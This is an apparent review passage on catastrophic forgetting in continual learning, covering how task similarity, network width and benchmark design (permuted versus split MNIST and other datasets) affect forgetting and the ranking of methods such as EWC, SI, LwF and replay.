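| Overparameterisation β | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.273 | 0.535 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| approaching 1 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0 |

Even at β = 0.9, with ten times as many dimensions as the data need, forgetting is still worst for the least similar tasks. It becomes worst for moderately similar tasks only at a β of about 0.946, with about 19 times as many dimensions as the data need.

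The peak appears because, as β rises from 0.9 to 0.99, forgetting falls from 0.119 to 0.010 at α = 1, where the tasks are least similar, but remains at 0.061 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5 the two tasks share half of each input, and adding dimensions can't remove that overlap. So overparameterisation does not always prevent forgetting, even in a linear model with unlimited dimensions.

### Angles between random directions

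Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, had already found that intermediate similarity was the worst case for two tasks, apparently at any level of overparameterisation. They measured similarity by the principal angles between the subspaces that the two tasks' inputs occupy. If each task has a single input, there is just one such angle, the one between the two inputs. They proved that a linear model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. If there is one angle θ, the forgetting averaged over both tasks can reach

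½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ),

which is largest at 45°.

This seems to conflict with the result that forgetting rises steadily at low β. Goldfarb and colleagues explain that the angle a random transformation produces depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in p dimensions is typically about 1/√p. In two dimensions that is 0.71, an angle of about 45°, so a completely random transformation tends to produce the intermediate angles that Evron and colleagues found most harmful. In 784 dimensions it is 0.036, an angle of about 88°, so a complete transformation makes the tasks almost unrelated.

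The most harmful angle θ also changes if the model alternates between the two tasks. The maximum forgetting is then ½(cos²θ)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − cos²θ), where k counts every training period on either task. This peaks at 45° for k = 2, at 30° for k = 4, and at about 13° after ten full rounds. The peak moves to smaller angles because nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each round reverses only a little of it. Permuted MNIST experiments usually visit each task once, so k = 2 is the relevant case.

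### Networks with 400 and 20 units per layer

To test the theory on neural networks, Goldfarb and colleagues trained fully connected networks with plain gradient descent on up to four tasks, with 100 passes through each. They used MNIST and EMNIST, a harder set of handwritten letters with 26 classes, and averaged the results over ten runs at each permutation size.

With layers of 400 units, the test error on the first task was highest when the permuted square was about 16 to 24 pixels wide. Squares of that size cover 33% to 73% of the pixels, a range centred near the 50% the theory predicts. The match is closer than the theory would lead one to expect, because α is a share of randomly chosen dimensions, while the permuted square covers the part of the image where the ink is. Fully shuffled images also overlap more than random directions would.

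Goldfarb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 units per layer for MNIST and 40 for EMNIST. These smaller networks still fitted the training data and had similar test errors on a single task, so they were large enough to learn the tasks. The peak in forgetting was less pronounced, and fully shuffled tasks caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but it also predicts a steady rise in forgetting at low β, which the smaller networks did not show. They may still have been too overparameterised.

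A simulation with the linear model came closer to both shapes. With 3,000 dimensions, forgetting peaked at intermediate task similarity, and with 500 it was highest for the least similar tasks. The simulation included noise and used average-case data, so the pattern doesn't depend on the worst-case data in the theorem.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) connects linear models to neural networks. If a network's weights change very little during training, the network behaves like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of its output with respect to each weight. This is called lazy training. In rich training, by contrast, the hidden layers learn new features. Goldfarb and colleagues compared these gradients for each original image and its shuffled version. The correlation fell steadily from very high to very low as the permutation size grew. So permutation size controls how similar the two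 images are in the network's gradients, at least in the lazy regime.

### Wider networks

The theory predicts that extra dimensions help most when the tasks are fully shuffled. At α = 1, the linear formula for forgetting is d/p + 2(d/p)² − (d/p)³, so once p is large, multiplying the dimensions by ten cuts forgetting to about a tenth. In *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, Goldfarb and Hand (2022) had found that making a network larger improved the results of plain gradient descent on fully permuted MNIST by about as much as leading methods against forgetting did.

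The best-known measurements of width come from rotated digits. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, used five tasks in which the MNIST images were turned by 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°, with five passes through each. Average forgetting is the drop from each task's best accuracy to its final accuracy:

| Units per hidden layer | Average forgetting (points) | Final average accuracy | Accuracy just after learning each task |
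|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 36.9 | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 31.5 | 70.8% | 96.0% |
| 512 | 29.6 | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| 2,048 | 26.7 | 75.2% | 96.6% |

The wider networks also learned new tasks slightly better, so their better retention wasn't just a result of learning less. But making the network 64 times as wide removed only about a quarter of the forgetting. On CIFAR-100 photographs split into 20 tasks, making a convolutional network eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points.

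Depth did not have the same benefit. On the rotated digits, a network with eight layers of 128 units forgot 35.4 points, while one with two layers of 256 units and roughly as many weights forgot 31.4. Mirzadeh and colleagues found larger gradients in the first layer of deeper networks, which may push the weights further from the old solution.

They also argued that capacity alone can't explain the effect of width. They constructed two tasks on which gradient descent makes a two-layer network without nonlinear units forget, but not a linear model, even though both can represent the same functions. In their experiments, the gradients of wider networks were closer to perpendicular between tasks and had more entries near zero, and the weights stayed closer to the first task's solution. All three would reduce interference, but they tend to occur together in wide networks, so we can't tell from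 the experiments how much each contributes.

In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of width and laziness by comparing two rules for scaling a network's outputs and learning rate as it gets wider. Under the first, which matches common practice, training becomes lazier with width, meaning the hidden features change less. Under the second, the hidden features change about as much in a wide network as in a narrow one. Width reduced forgetting only under the first rule. The result held on CIFAR-10 photographs split by class and in a small permuted MNIST experiment with two tasks and only 30 images.

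This would reconcile two conflicting results. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that width helps, but Wenger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the benefit disappears with longer training. Graldi and colleagues revisited that experiment and found that long training and fairly high learning rates took the networks further from the lazy regime, while width by itself had no effect.

A lazy network, which barely changes its features, learns new tasks less well. Graldi and colleagues varied the amount of feature learning with a setting, γ₀, from nearly 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich). Overall performance was best at about 0.1 on both the split CIFAR-10 and permuted MNIST tasks. Above that, forgetting rose sharply and widening the network did not help.

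They also varied the permutation size, using a very wide network. The more similar the tasks were, the less the features changed and the higher γ₀ could go before forgetting began. Between those thresholds, the least similar tasks are therefore the most at risk, as one might expect. The linear theory predicts that forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity, but that peak might not survive when the features are free to change.

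### Overlap and error in other theories

*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* concludes that forgetting gets worse as tasks become more alike. For lazy networks, it proves an upper limit on forgetting equal to the squared cosine of the smallest angle between the two tasks times a term for the residual (what the network still gets wrong on the new task). More overlap raises the limit if the residual is fixed, but similar tasks usually leave smaller residuals, and with zero residual there is no forgetting. Evron and colleagues also point out that the limit is loose, so actual forgetting can fall as the limit rises.

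Ramasesh and colleagues found both patterns in experiments on photographs. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of objects, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together, forgetting was worse for the classes that resembled those in the second task.

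They attribute this to a difference in how the two networks represented the images. The first network had never needed to distinguish animals from objects, so both possible second tasks overlapped with what it knew, and animals caused larger errors. The network with four classes had learned to separate animals from objects, which protected whichever kind the second task left out. To test this explanation, they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and found that this could reduce forgetting.

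Forgetting can also peak in the middle in networks whose features change. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, analysed a small "student" network that learned from two "teacher" networks in turn. The teachers supplied the correct outputs for random inputs, and the angle between their first-layer weights determined how similar the two tasks were. The student forgot most at intermediate similarity. This suggests that lazy training is not the only cause of the peak, although the student had a separate output head for each teacher, unlike a network in the usual permuted MNIST test.

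Lee and colleagues also distinguished similarity in the features a task uses from similarity in its readout, the way those features map to outputs. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula for both in a linear model whose inputs and outputs come from a few hidden variables. If a is the correlation between the tasks' features and b the correlation between their readouts, the share of the first task's performance that the model retains is

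1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1).

When the readouts are identical (b = 1), the loss is a²(1 − a)². With a = 1 − α, this is the result of Goldfarb and colleagues for highly overparameterised models. When the features are the same but the readouts are unrelated (a = 1, b = 0), retention is −1, so the error on the first task is twice that of an untrained model. When the features are unrelated (a = 0), the model retains everything, whatever the readouts. Permuting pixels changes the features but keeps the readout, so it is one of the milder kinds of change.

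Hiratani tested forgetting on MNIST by permuting some of the pixels and, separately, changing the target outputs. The target for each digit was a random projection of its four-bit binary code. A network with one hidden layer retained much of the first task when only the pixels changed, but when only the targets changed, it ended up worse on the first task than before any training.

With identical readouts, the same experiment initially showed the worst retention at intermediate feature similarity. After long training, this dip disappeared and retention changed in only one direction as similarity increased. Since identical tasks cause no forgetting, the least similar tasks must now have had the worst retention. This fits the finding that long training moves networks away from the lazy regime, but Goldfarb and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes and forgetting still peaked at intermediate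 similarity. The peak probably depends on learning rate, width, the form of the output and the number of passes, and none of these experiments varied all four together.

*Formalizing Forgetting* (October 2026) varies how many of a later task's classes are absent from the first task, with four other tasks in between. It finds that forgetting rises steadily as fewer classes overlap, instead of peaking. Its theoretical limit on forgetting never falls as tasks become less similar, but as with the earlier kernel result, a limit can rise without forgetting rising. The experimental result is easier to reconcile with Hiratani's formula, because new classes require new answers to images that may share many features with the old ones, whereas permuted tasks keep the answers and change the features.

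### Partial permutation as a control

Some of these disagreements come from using the word "similarity" for different things. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes similarity in the data as they arrive, similarity between the tasks a researcher divides them into, and similarity as the network represents it. Benchmarks usually specify the data, while theories that predict forgetting mostly use measures that depend on the network. Permutation size describes the images, so the same size of permuted square can produce quite different amounts of overlap in two networks.

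In a small teacher–student experiment, Korte and colleagues let the teacher's weights drift along a path while the student learned. The further the weights drifted, the higher the student's final error across the whole path. Dividing the same path into more tasks, with total computation held fixed, also changed which parts the student retained. Even when the similarity between two tasks is controlled, it may therefore not predict forgetting over a long sequence of tasks.

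*A Noise Optimum in Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Howe, 2026) raises a more specific objection to partial permutation. Howe was studying a method that adds random noise to weights while pulling them back toward their old values. Moderate noise improved retention on split MNIST, but any noise made it worse on fully permuted MNIST with ten tasks. Howe suspected that noise helps only when tasks share structure, and tried to find where it stops helping by shuffling anywhere from a quarter to all of the pixels.

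The benefit didn't appear at any setting, but the test couldn't show why. When more pixels stay in place, the tasks share more structure but also interfere less with each other. Howe calls partial permutation a "confounded instrument" for this reason. Forgetting was mild in every version, so the benefit may have been absent because interference was weak, not because the tasks lacked shared structure.

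To separate them, Howe compared permuted digits with digits rotated by 8° per task. Without noise, the two retained almost the same accuracy (0.62 and 0.63). Noise helped on the rotated digits, by 0.009, but not on the permuted ones. This supports the idea that shared structure matters, although the gain is tiny and Howe could not find a single measure of structure that predicted it.

The curve that Goldfarb and colleagues measured is still valid despite this objection, since they set out to vary overall similarity and did so. But a larger permuted square both increases the errors on the new task and reduces its overlap with the old one, and the curve shows only the combined effect. Separating the two effects would require measuring the errors and the overlap at each permutation size, during training as well as at the switch between tasks.

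## How the ranking of methods changes with the test

Howe's noise improved retention on split MNIST and reduced it on permuted MNIST. The ranking of much better-known methods also changes between tests, and changing what the network has to output can have as much effect as changing the data. On the same ten permutations, EWC can score above 90% with one output requirement and below 30% with another.

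### Three questions about a permuted digit

In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias classify tests of forgetting by two criteria. One is whether the network receives the task identity when it is tested. The other is whether it has to work out the task identity for itself. This gives three questions for a permuted image, each with a counterpart for split MNIST:

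| Question about a permuted image | Counterpart in split MNIST | Usual name | Outputs for ten permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which digit is it, given the permutation? | Which of these two digits is it? | Task-incremental | Ten heads of 10 units |
| Which digit is it, with the permutation unknown? | Is it the first or second digit of its pair? | Domain-incremental | One head of 10 units |
| Which digit and which permutation is it? | Which of the ten digits is it? | Class-incremental | One head of 100 units |

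If the network is given the permutation's identity, each task can have its own output head, and the other heads stay switched off. If the network isn't given the permutation's identity and only has to classify the digit, all tasks share ten output units, as in the usual form of permuted MNIST. If the network has to identify both the digit and the permutation, a 7 in the first permutation and a 7 in the second are different classes, so each combination needs its own output unit.

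How much forgetting a low score indicates depends on the test and on what the network is asked to predict. Suppose a network answers its last task perfectly and has lost everything else. With the task unknown, it would still score about 60% on split MNIST, because guessing between two answers is right half the time, but only 19% on ten permutations. If it had to choose among all the classes and always picked one from the last task, it would score 20% on split MNIST and 10% on the permutations.

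### The same methods on permuted and split digits

Van de Ven and Tolias ran each method on ten permuted tasks and on the five tasks of split MNIST, once for each question. For the permuted tasks, the networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained for 5,000 gradient steps per task. For split MNIST, they had layers of 400 units and trained for 2,000 steps per task. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

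Besides EWC and SI, they tested generative replay, in which a second network learns to produce images like those of earlier tasks. A copy of the old classifier labels these images, either with its most likely answer (a hard label) or with its probabilities for every answer (a soft label). The average accuracies after the last task, in percent, were:

| Method | Permuted, task given | Permuted, task unknown | Permuted, digit and task | Split, task given | Split, task unknown | Split, all ten digits |
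|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
| SI | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay, hard labels | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Generative replay, soft labels | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
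| All tasks together | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

On permuted digits, EWC closes 83% of the gap between plain training and training on all tasks together. On split digits it closes only 12%, although the two "task unknown" columns are formally the same kind of problem, in which the inputs change and the outputs stay the same. SI scores slightly higher than generative replay with hard labels on permuted digits, but 30 points lower on split digits.

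Plain training also loses much less on permuted digits. Its 59.2% on split digits is about what a network would get by guessing on every task except the last. Its 78.5% on permuted digits is far above the 19% that guessing would give. (One explanation for the difference concerns how confident the network's mistakes are when a new task begins.)

When the network is told the task, EWC works well on both sequences. When it has to identify the task, EWC and SI fail on both, and only replay works. Van de Ven and Tolias also tested iCaRL, which stores 2,000 old images and assigns each new image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own. It reached about 95% on both sequences when it had to identify the task.

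The ranking on split digits depends heavily on tuning. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias had reported 85.5% for EWC on split digits with the task given, barely above plain training. EWC's accuracy rose to 98.6% when they tried much stronger penalties. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients are tiny by the end of a task. The Fisher information, an average of squared gradients, is even smaller, so the penalty needs a very large multiplier to have any effect.

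Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scored 94.7% on permuted digits in both papers. A method that does well on permuted digits but fails on split ones may have the wrong settings for the split test. The researchers chose their settings by test accuracy on all the tasks, which they acknowledge breaks the rule that a network should train on each task once, in order.

### Why Learning without Forgetting fails on permuted digits

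Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem, stores no old images. Before each new task, it saves a copy of the network. It then runs the new images through the copy and trains the network to keep matching the copy's output probabilities while learning the new labels.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) did as well as the best replay method on split digits when the network was given the task, but it did worse than plain training on permuted digits, whether or not the network was given the permutation.

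LwF uses the new images as stand-ins for the old ones. This is reasonable for split digits because 2s and 3s contain strokes like those in 0s and 1s, so a network that keeps its old answers on 2s and 3s will tend to keep them on 0s and 1s. Images under a new permutation don't resemble the old ones, and Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that LwF fails on permuted digits because the inputs of the different tasks are uncorrelated.

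This explains why LwF doesn't help, but not why it does harm. The harm may come from how the loss is weighted. On the tenth task, the version tested gives the copy's outputs nine tenths of the weight and the correct labels one tenth. Suppose that, for a newly shuffled 7, the copy assigns a probability of 0.5 to the digit 3 and 0.05 to the digit 7. Ignoring a step that softens the probabilities, the loss for this image is lowest when the network assigns 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, to the 3 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, to the 7, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would still classify this 7 as a 3.

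The same conflict can arise on split digits with a shared head, where LwF scored only 71.5%. Separate heads remove it, because the old answers and the new labels then belong to different outputs. But on permuted digits, the network still has to preserve the old heads' responses to images they will never need to classify. That probably takes up weights the network could have used better.

### Using the task identity in the right layer

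Giving the networks the identity of the permutation made little difference in these experiments. SI scored 94.8% with it and 95.3% without it. This is probably because the networks used the task identity only to select an output head, while a permutation changes the inputs.

Task-specific weights would be better placed in the first layer than in the output layer. Permuted tasks can have solutions that differ only in the first layer, so a network with a separate first layer for each task could share all the layers above it. A network with separate output heads instead shares the first layer and keeps only the last one separate for each task.

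Van de Ven and Tolias tested this idea with context-dependent gating, which switches off a different random selection of hidden units for each task. When they replaced the separate heads with gating, every method improved. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 90.4% for plain training, from 94.7% to 96.9% for EWC, and from 69.8% to 84.2% for LwF.

*Three types of incremental learning*, a 2022 follow-up by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, reported similar results. In its supplement, plain training scored 78.9% with a shared head, 79.3% with separate heads and 90.6% with gating. The gating switched off 60% of the hidden units for each task, so two tasks shared on average only 16% of all hidden units.

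When the task identity is known, a much simpler solution is to train a separate small network for each task. The networks share no weights, so nothing is forgotten. Van de Ven and colleagues divided a fixed number of weights among such networks and reached 99.6% on split MNIST and 76.8% on CIFAR-100 photographs split into ten tasks. EWC scored 99.1% and 76.3%. Beating plain training is therefore an easy standard to meet when the task is given, and a method that shares weights should at least do better than small separate networks.

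### Plain optimisers and a store of old images

*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, by Hsu, Liu and colleagues, appeared in 2018 with much the same three questions, developed independently. It compared the leading methods with simpler alternatives, including three ordinary optimisers, a uniform L2 penalty on weight changes, and replay from a store of randomly chosen old images.

The layer sizes matched those of van de Ven and Tolias, and each result is an average of ten runs:

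| Method | Permuted, task given | Permuted, task unknown | Permuted, digit and task | Split, task given | Split, task unknown | Split, all ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.4 | 74.1 | 14.0 | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| SGD | 94.7 | 84.6 | 12.8 | 98.0 | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| Adagrad | 94.8 | 92.0 | 29.1 | 98.1 | 58.1 | 19.8 |
| L2 | 95.5 | 91.1 | 13.9 | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 95.4 | 91.0 | 26.3 | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
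| SI | 96.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| Simple replay | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |

EWC again does well on permuted digits unless the network must also identify the permutation, and it does well on split digits only when the network is told which task it is doing. The paper takes its figures for LwF and generative replay from the 2018 paper by van de Ven and Tolias, so they don't independently confirm the earlier results.

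Even on EWC's best test, a uniform penalty did as well as EWC when the permutation was unknown, although in the original experiment on three permutations the uniform penalty had prevented the network from learning the second task properly. Adagrad, with no penalty, did slightly better than EWC.

Adagrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients, so weights that changed a lot during earlier tasks move more slowly later. Hsu and colleagues suggest this is why it forgets less. It works a little like weight protection, but the researcher doesn't have to specify when the task changes. Switching from Adam to Adagrad gained 18 points, while switching from Adagrad to SI gained only 2. If a paper compares its method only with a plain network trained with Adam, much of the reported advantage could come from a poor choice of optimiser for the plain network.

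Simple replay drew half of each batch of 128 images from its store of earlier images. To make the comparison fair, Hsu and colleagues gave the store as much memory as SI and a variant of EWC need for their extra numbers. It held about 4,000 permuted images, or around 440 from each earlier task by the end of the sequence. With the task unknown, replay beat SI by 1.3 points on permuted digits and by 30 on split digits. Someone who saw only the permuted result might well decide that storing images wasn't worth the trouble.

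Separate heads raised plain training with Adam by 19 points in Hsu and colleagues' study, but by only 3 in van de Ven and Tolias's. The gap may arise because Hsu and colleagues normalised the pixel values, which removes the small average overlap between differently permuted images. This should reduce interference in the first layer, while separate heads prevent it in the output weights. This explanation is a guess, since neither study varied the normalisation.

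### Creating all the outputs in advance

EWC's 26.3% on the third question depends on how the output layer is set up. Hsu and colleagues normally added output units as new classes arrived. When they created all 100 units at the start and included them in training from the first task, EWC's accuracy rose to 92.0%. SI rose from 58.5% to 79.4%, and plain Adagrad from 29.1% to 79.5%. On split digits, EWC stayed at 19.8% after the same change.

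When the network has all its output units from the start, the units for later permutations learn during the first task to give low outputs for its images. A penalty can then protect what they have learned. A unit added later has never been trained on images from the first permutation, so it hasn't learned to give low outputs for them.

According to van de Ven and colleagues, protecting weights doesn't work for split digits because it preserves the distinction between 0 and 1 but gives the network no way to learn the distinction between 1 and 2, which never appear in the same task. Differently permuted images do not appear together either, but they are much easier to tell apart. A network trained on all ten permutations at once was about as accurate when it had to name both the digit and the permutation (98.0%) as when it had to name only the digit (97.9%).

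The common claim that weight protection fails whenever a network must identify the task is too strong for permuted digits, although it does hold if each task's outputs are added when that task arrives. For split digits, the claim holds whether or not outputs are added this way, and van de Ven and colleagues likewise found little difference between the two arrangements on split data.

### Digits, birds and sounds

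Kemker and colleagues tested whether results on permuted MNIST carry over to larger datasets. They used photographs of 200 bird species (CUB-200), with about 30 training images of each, and 100 classes of sounds from YouTube videos (AudioSet). Pre-trained networks had converted each photograph into 2,048 features and each sound clip into 1,280.

There were three kinds of test. In the first, each task permuted the features. In the second, the network learned half the classes and then the others one at a time. In the third, it learned birds and then sounds, or the reverse.

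The comparison included a plain fully connected network, EWC and four other methods:

- PathNet searches for a path through a large network for each task and then freezes it. Each task has its own output layer, so PathNet needs the task identity at test time.
- GeppNet arranges its hidden units in a grid, where neighbouring units respond to similar inputs. It stores all the training data and replays it.
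- GeppNet+STM adds a short-term memory for unfamiliar examples, which it replays in a separate "sleep" phase.
- The fixed expansion layer (FEL) network passes its activity through a large layer of fixed, sparse connections, so that each example changes only some of the weights.

Kemker and colleagues defined three scores. For T tasks, they are averages over every stage after the first:

Ω_base = (1/(T − 1)) Σ α_base,ᵢ / α_ideal

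Ω_new = (1/(T − 1)) Σ α_new,ᵢ

Ω_all = (1/(T − 1)) Σ α_all,ᵢ / α_ideal

The sums run from i = 2 to T. After task i, α_base,ᵢ is the accuracy on the first task, α_new,ᵢ is the accuracy on the task just learned, and α_all,ᵢ is the accuracy on all tasks so far. Dividing by α_ideal, the accuracy of a plain network trained on all the data at once, makes easy and hard datasets more comparable.

In the invented example from earlier, accuracy on the first of three tasks falls from 97% to 88% and then 70%, and accuracy on the second falls from 97% to 86%. If α_ideal is 97%, Ω_base is 0.81, Ω_new is 0.97 and Ω_all is 0.91. Unlike average accuracy after the last task, these scores also include accuracy measured earlier in training.

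(The published Ω_new values for permuted data also seem to include a division by α_ideal. The plain network scores 0.957 on permuted sounds, although a network trained on all the sounds at once gets only 46.1% of them right.)

The Ω_all scores were:

| Method | Permuted digits | Permuted birds | Permuted sounds | Digits added singly | Birds added singly | Sounds added singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
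| Plain network | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.446 | 0.181 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| EWC | 0.746 | 0.762 | 0.251 | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| PathNet | 0.848 | 0.655 | 0.615 | – | – | – |
| GeppNet | 0.364 | 0.145 | 0.343 | 0.922 | 0.585 | 0.947 |
| GeppNet+STM | 0.326 | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.824 | 0.626 | 0.920 |
| FEL | 0.279 | 0.184 | 0.239 | 0.439 | 0.361 | 0.240 |

EWC had the best score on permuted birds, 0.762, but scored only 0.094 when the bird species arrived one at a time. GeppNet's score rose from 0.145 to 0.585. On permuted birds, GeppNet kept much of the first task (Ω_base was 0.606) but learned almost nothing afterwards (Ω_new was 0.029). When species arrived singly, EWC lost most of the first hundred and learned none of the new ones. The plain network learned each new species perfectly and forgot the rest, as expected when the current training data have only one correct answer.

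Kemker and colleagues call EWC the second-best method on permuted data, but by their averages over the three datasets it is third, with 0.586, behind PathNet (0.706) and the plain network (0.594). EWC beat the plain network on digits and birds but did so badly on sounds that its average was lower. PathNet's lead isn't quite fair, because only PathNet was given the task each test example came from.

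On permuted digits, EWC retained the first task about as well as the plain network (Ω_base of 0.437 and 0.434, respectively). This result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. The network had layers of only 400 units, and the stopping rule used no data from earlier tasks. When Kemker and colleagues searched for good settings and adopted the original stopping rule, EWC performed much as originally reported.

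EWC did best when the tasks switched between birds and sounds. The plain network's accuracy on birds fell from 61.8% to 20.3% after it learned the sounds, while EWC's fell only from 64.3% to 58.6%. In the opposite order, EWC's accuracy on sounds barely changed, from 47.4% to 47.1%. PathNet retained the birds almost as well as EWC, but when it learned sounds first, its accuracy on them fell from 44.7% to 3.2%.

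Kemker and colleagues suggest that EWC works best when features are not redundant. By their measure, 22% of the bird features were non-redundant, compared with 10% of the sound features and 5% of the MNIST pixels. Among the permuted datasets, EWC did best on the birds, but it did worse on the sounds than on the more redundant MNIST digits, and three datasets are too few to test the idea.

The ranking also changed when the methods were tuned differently. In the main experiment, all the methods had roughly the same number of trainable weights. When Kemker and colleagues instead tuned each method's size and other settings for each dataset, EWC's score on permuted birds dropped to 0.525, below the plain network's 0.619. Its score on birds added one at a time rose to 0.302. FEL's score on permuted birds rose from 0.184 to 0.732, the best of any method, though its model grew from about 6 to 209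 megabytes.

They concluded that tuning did not change which methods were best. That conclusion holds for GeppNet's lead over EWC when classes arrive one at a time, but not for EWC's lead on the permuted bird dataset.

### What a permuted score predicts

The 2022 experiments allow a direct comparison, because one group tested the same methods on three sequences with a shared head and the task unknown:

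| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.9 | 60.1 | 18.4 |
| EWC | 94.3 | 63.0 | 21.7 |
| SI | 95.3 | 66.9 | 22.6 |
| LwF | 62.2 | 71.2 | 29.5 |
| Generative replay | 95.2 | 95.6 | 20.5 |
| Replay of stored images | 93.6 | 93.8 | 39.0 |
| All tasks together | 97.9 | 98.6 | 46.9 |

Of the five methods against forgetting, the two that rank lowest on permuted digits rank highest on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Generative replay falls from second place to last, probably because photographs are much harder to generate than digits. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because replay had ten stored images per class on permuted digits and 100 on the other two sequences, and the CIFAR-100 networks began with frozen, pre-trained convolutional layers. But these differences can't explain why LwF does worse than plain training on permuted digits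 and clearly better on both split sequences.

A method's score on permuted inputs is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work when the tasks contain different classes, and small differences between scores are even weaker evidence. Replay of stored images is the safest choice across these tests, although SI scores higher in the permuted column.

Results on permuted tasks better predict how a method will perform on another sequence of tasks when that sequence resembles the permuted one and the network is asked to do the same thing. Loke and colleagues found that EWC reduced forgetting on rotated digits as well as permuted ones. Rotation, like permutation, changes the inputs but keeps the labels.

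When the network is given the task identity, the broad ranking of methods can stay the same even when the data change greatly. Hsu and colleagues built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets, including digits, letters, clothing and photographs. A fully connected network's final average accuracy was 58.1% with Adam, 77.9% with Adagrad and 80.5% with well-tuned SI. The order was the same on ten permuted tasks with the task identity given, where only three points separated the methods. But with the worst penalty strength they tried on the 78 tasks, SI reached only 66.3%, below Adagrad. In a convolutional network, badly tuned SI did worse than plain Adam.

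Researchers seem to have accepted some of the criticism of permuted-input tests. In 2022, van de Ven and colleagues wrote that permuted MNIST had fallen out of regular use because people considered it too artificial. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) calls it "an unreliable indicator of continual learning ability" and moves its results on the test to an appendix.

Other recent papers use permuted tasks alongside other tests. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) compares its method with replay, EWC and SI on permuted digits, rotated digits and sequences that add classes. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses five permuted tasks and split versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* uses twenty permuted tasks with a shared head and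 photograph tasks with separate heads, so its tests differ in both the data and what the network must do.

The ranking of methods may change even when the dataset and the question stay the same. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) compared SI, LwF, a variant of EWC and two replay methods on five image datasets split by class, with the task identity given and 11 random task orders. On all five datasets, the ranking changed with the number of network layers the researchers trained. The study's tasks held different classes, so it doesn't show how much rankings on permuted tasks would change. But most permuted experiments train every layer, while many systems for photographs, including the CIFAR-100 networks in the 2022 comparison, freeze their early layers.

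## Why permuted tasks are an easy case for weight protection

Networks trained with weight protection methods such as EWC retain ten permutations well, but they forget split digits almost completely when they have to choose among all ten digits. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Sebastian Farquhar and Yarin Gal trace the difference to how a trained network responds to the first images of a new task. These images usually resemble ones from earlier tasks, so the network makes confident mistakes. Permuted digits look unlike anything the network has seen, so it makes less confident mistakes, and correcting them does less damage to what it has already learned.

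Farquhar and Gal give the example of a Mars rover that has to learn to drive on new terrain without forgetting the old. Loose and firm soil produce similar sensor readings. To make the problem resemble permuted MNIST, someone would have to rewire every sensor at random whenever the ground changed. Randomising the pixels suited the original question about old concepts and new inputs, but Farquhar and Gal object to the later use of these tasks to rank methods for reducing forgetting.

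### Five requirements for a fair test

Farquhar and Gal propose that a test should meet five requirements:

1. Later tasks resemble earlier ones closely enough that the network sometimes gives a confident old answer early in training.
2. All tasks share one output head.
3. The network does not receive the task identity when it is tested.
4. The network cannot freely retrain on old tasks.
5. There are more than two tasks.

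Permuted MNIST in its usual form, with ten permutations and a shared head, fails only the requirement that tasks resemble each other. Versions that give each permutation its own head, and tell the network which one to use, also fail the requirements on shared heads and task identity. The original 2013 version, with only two permutations, also had too few tasks.

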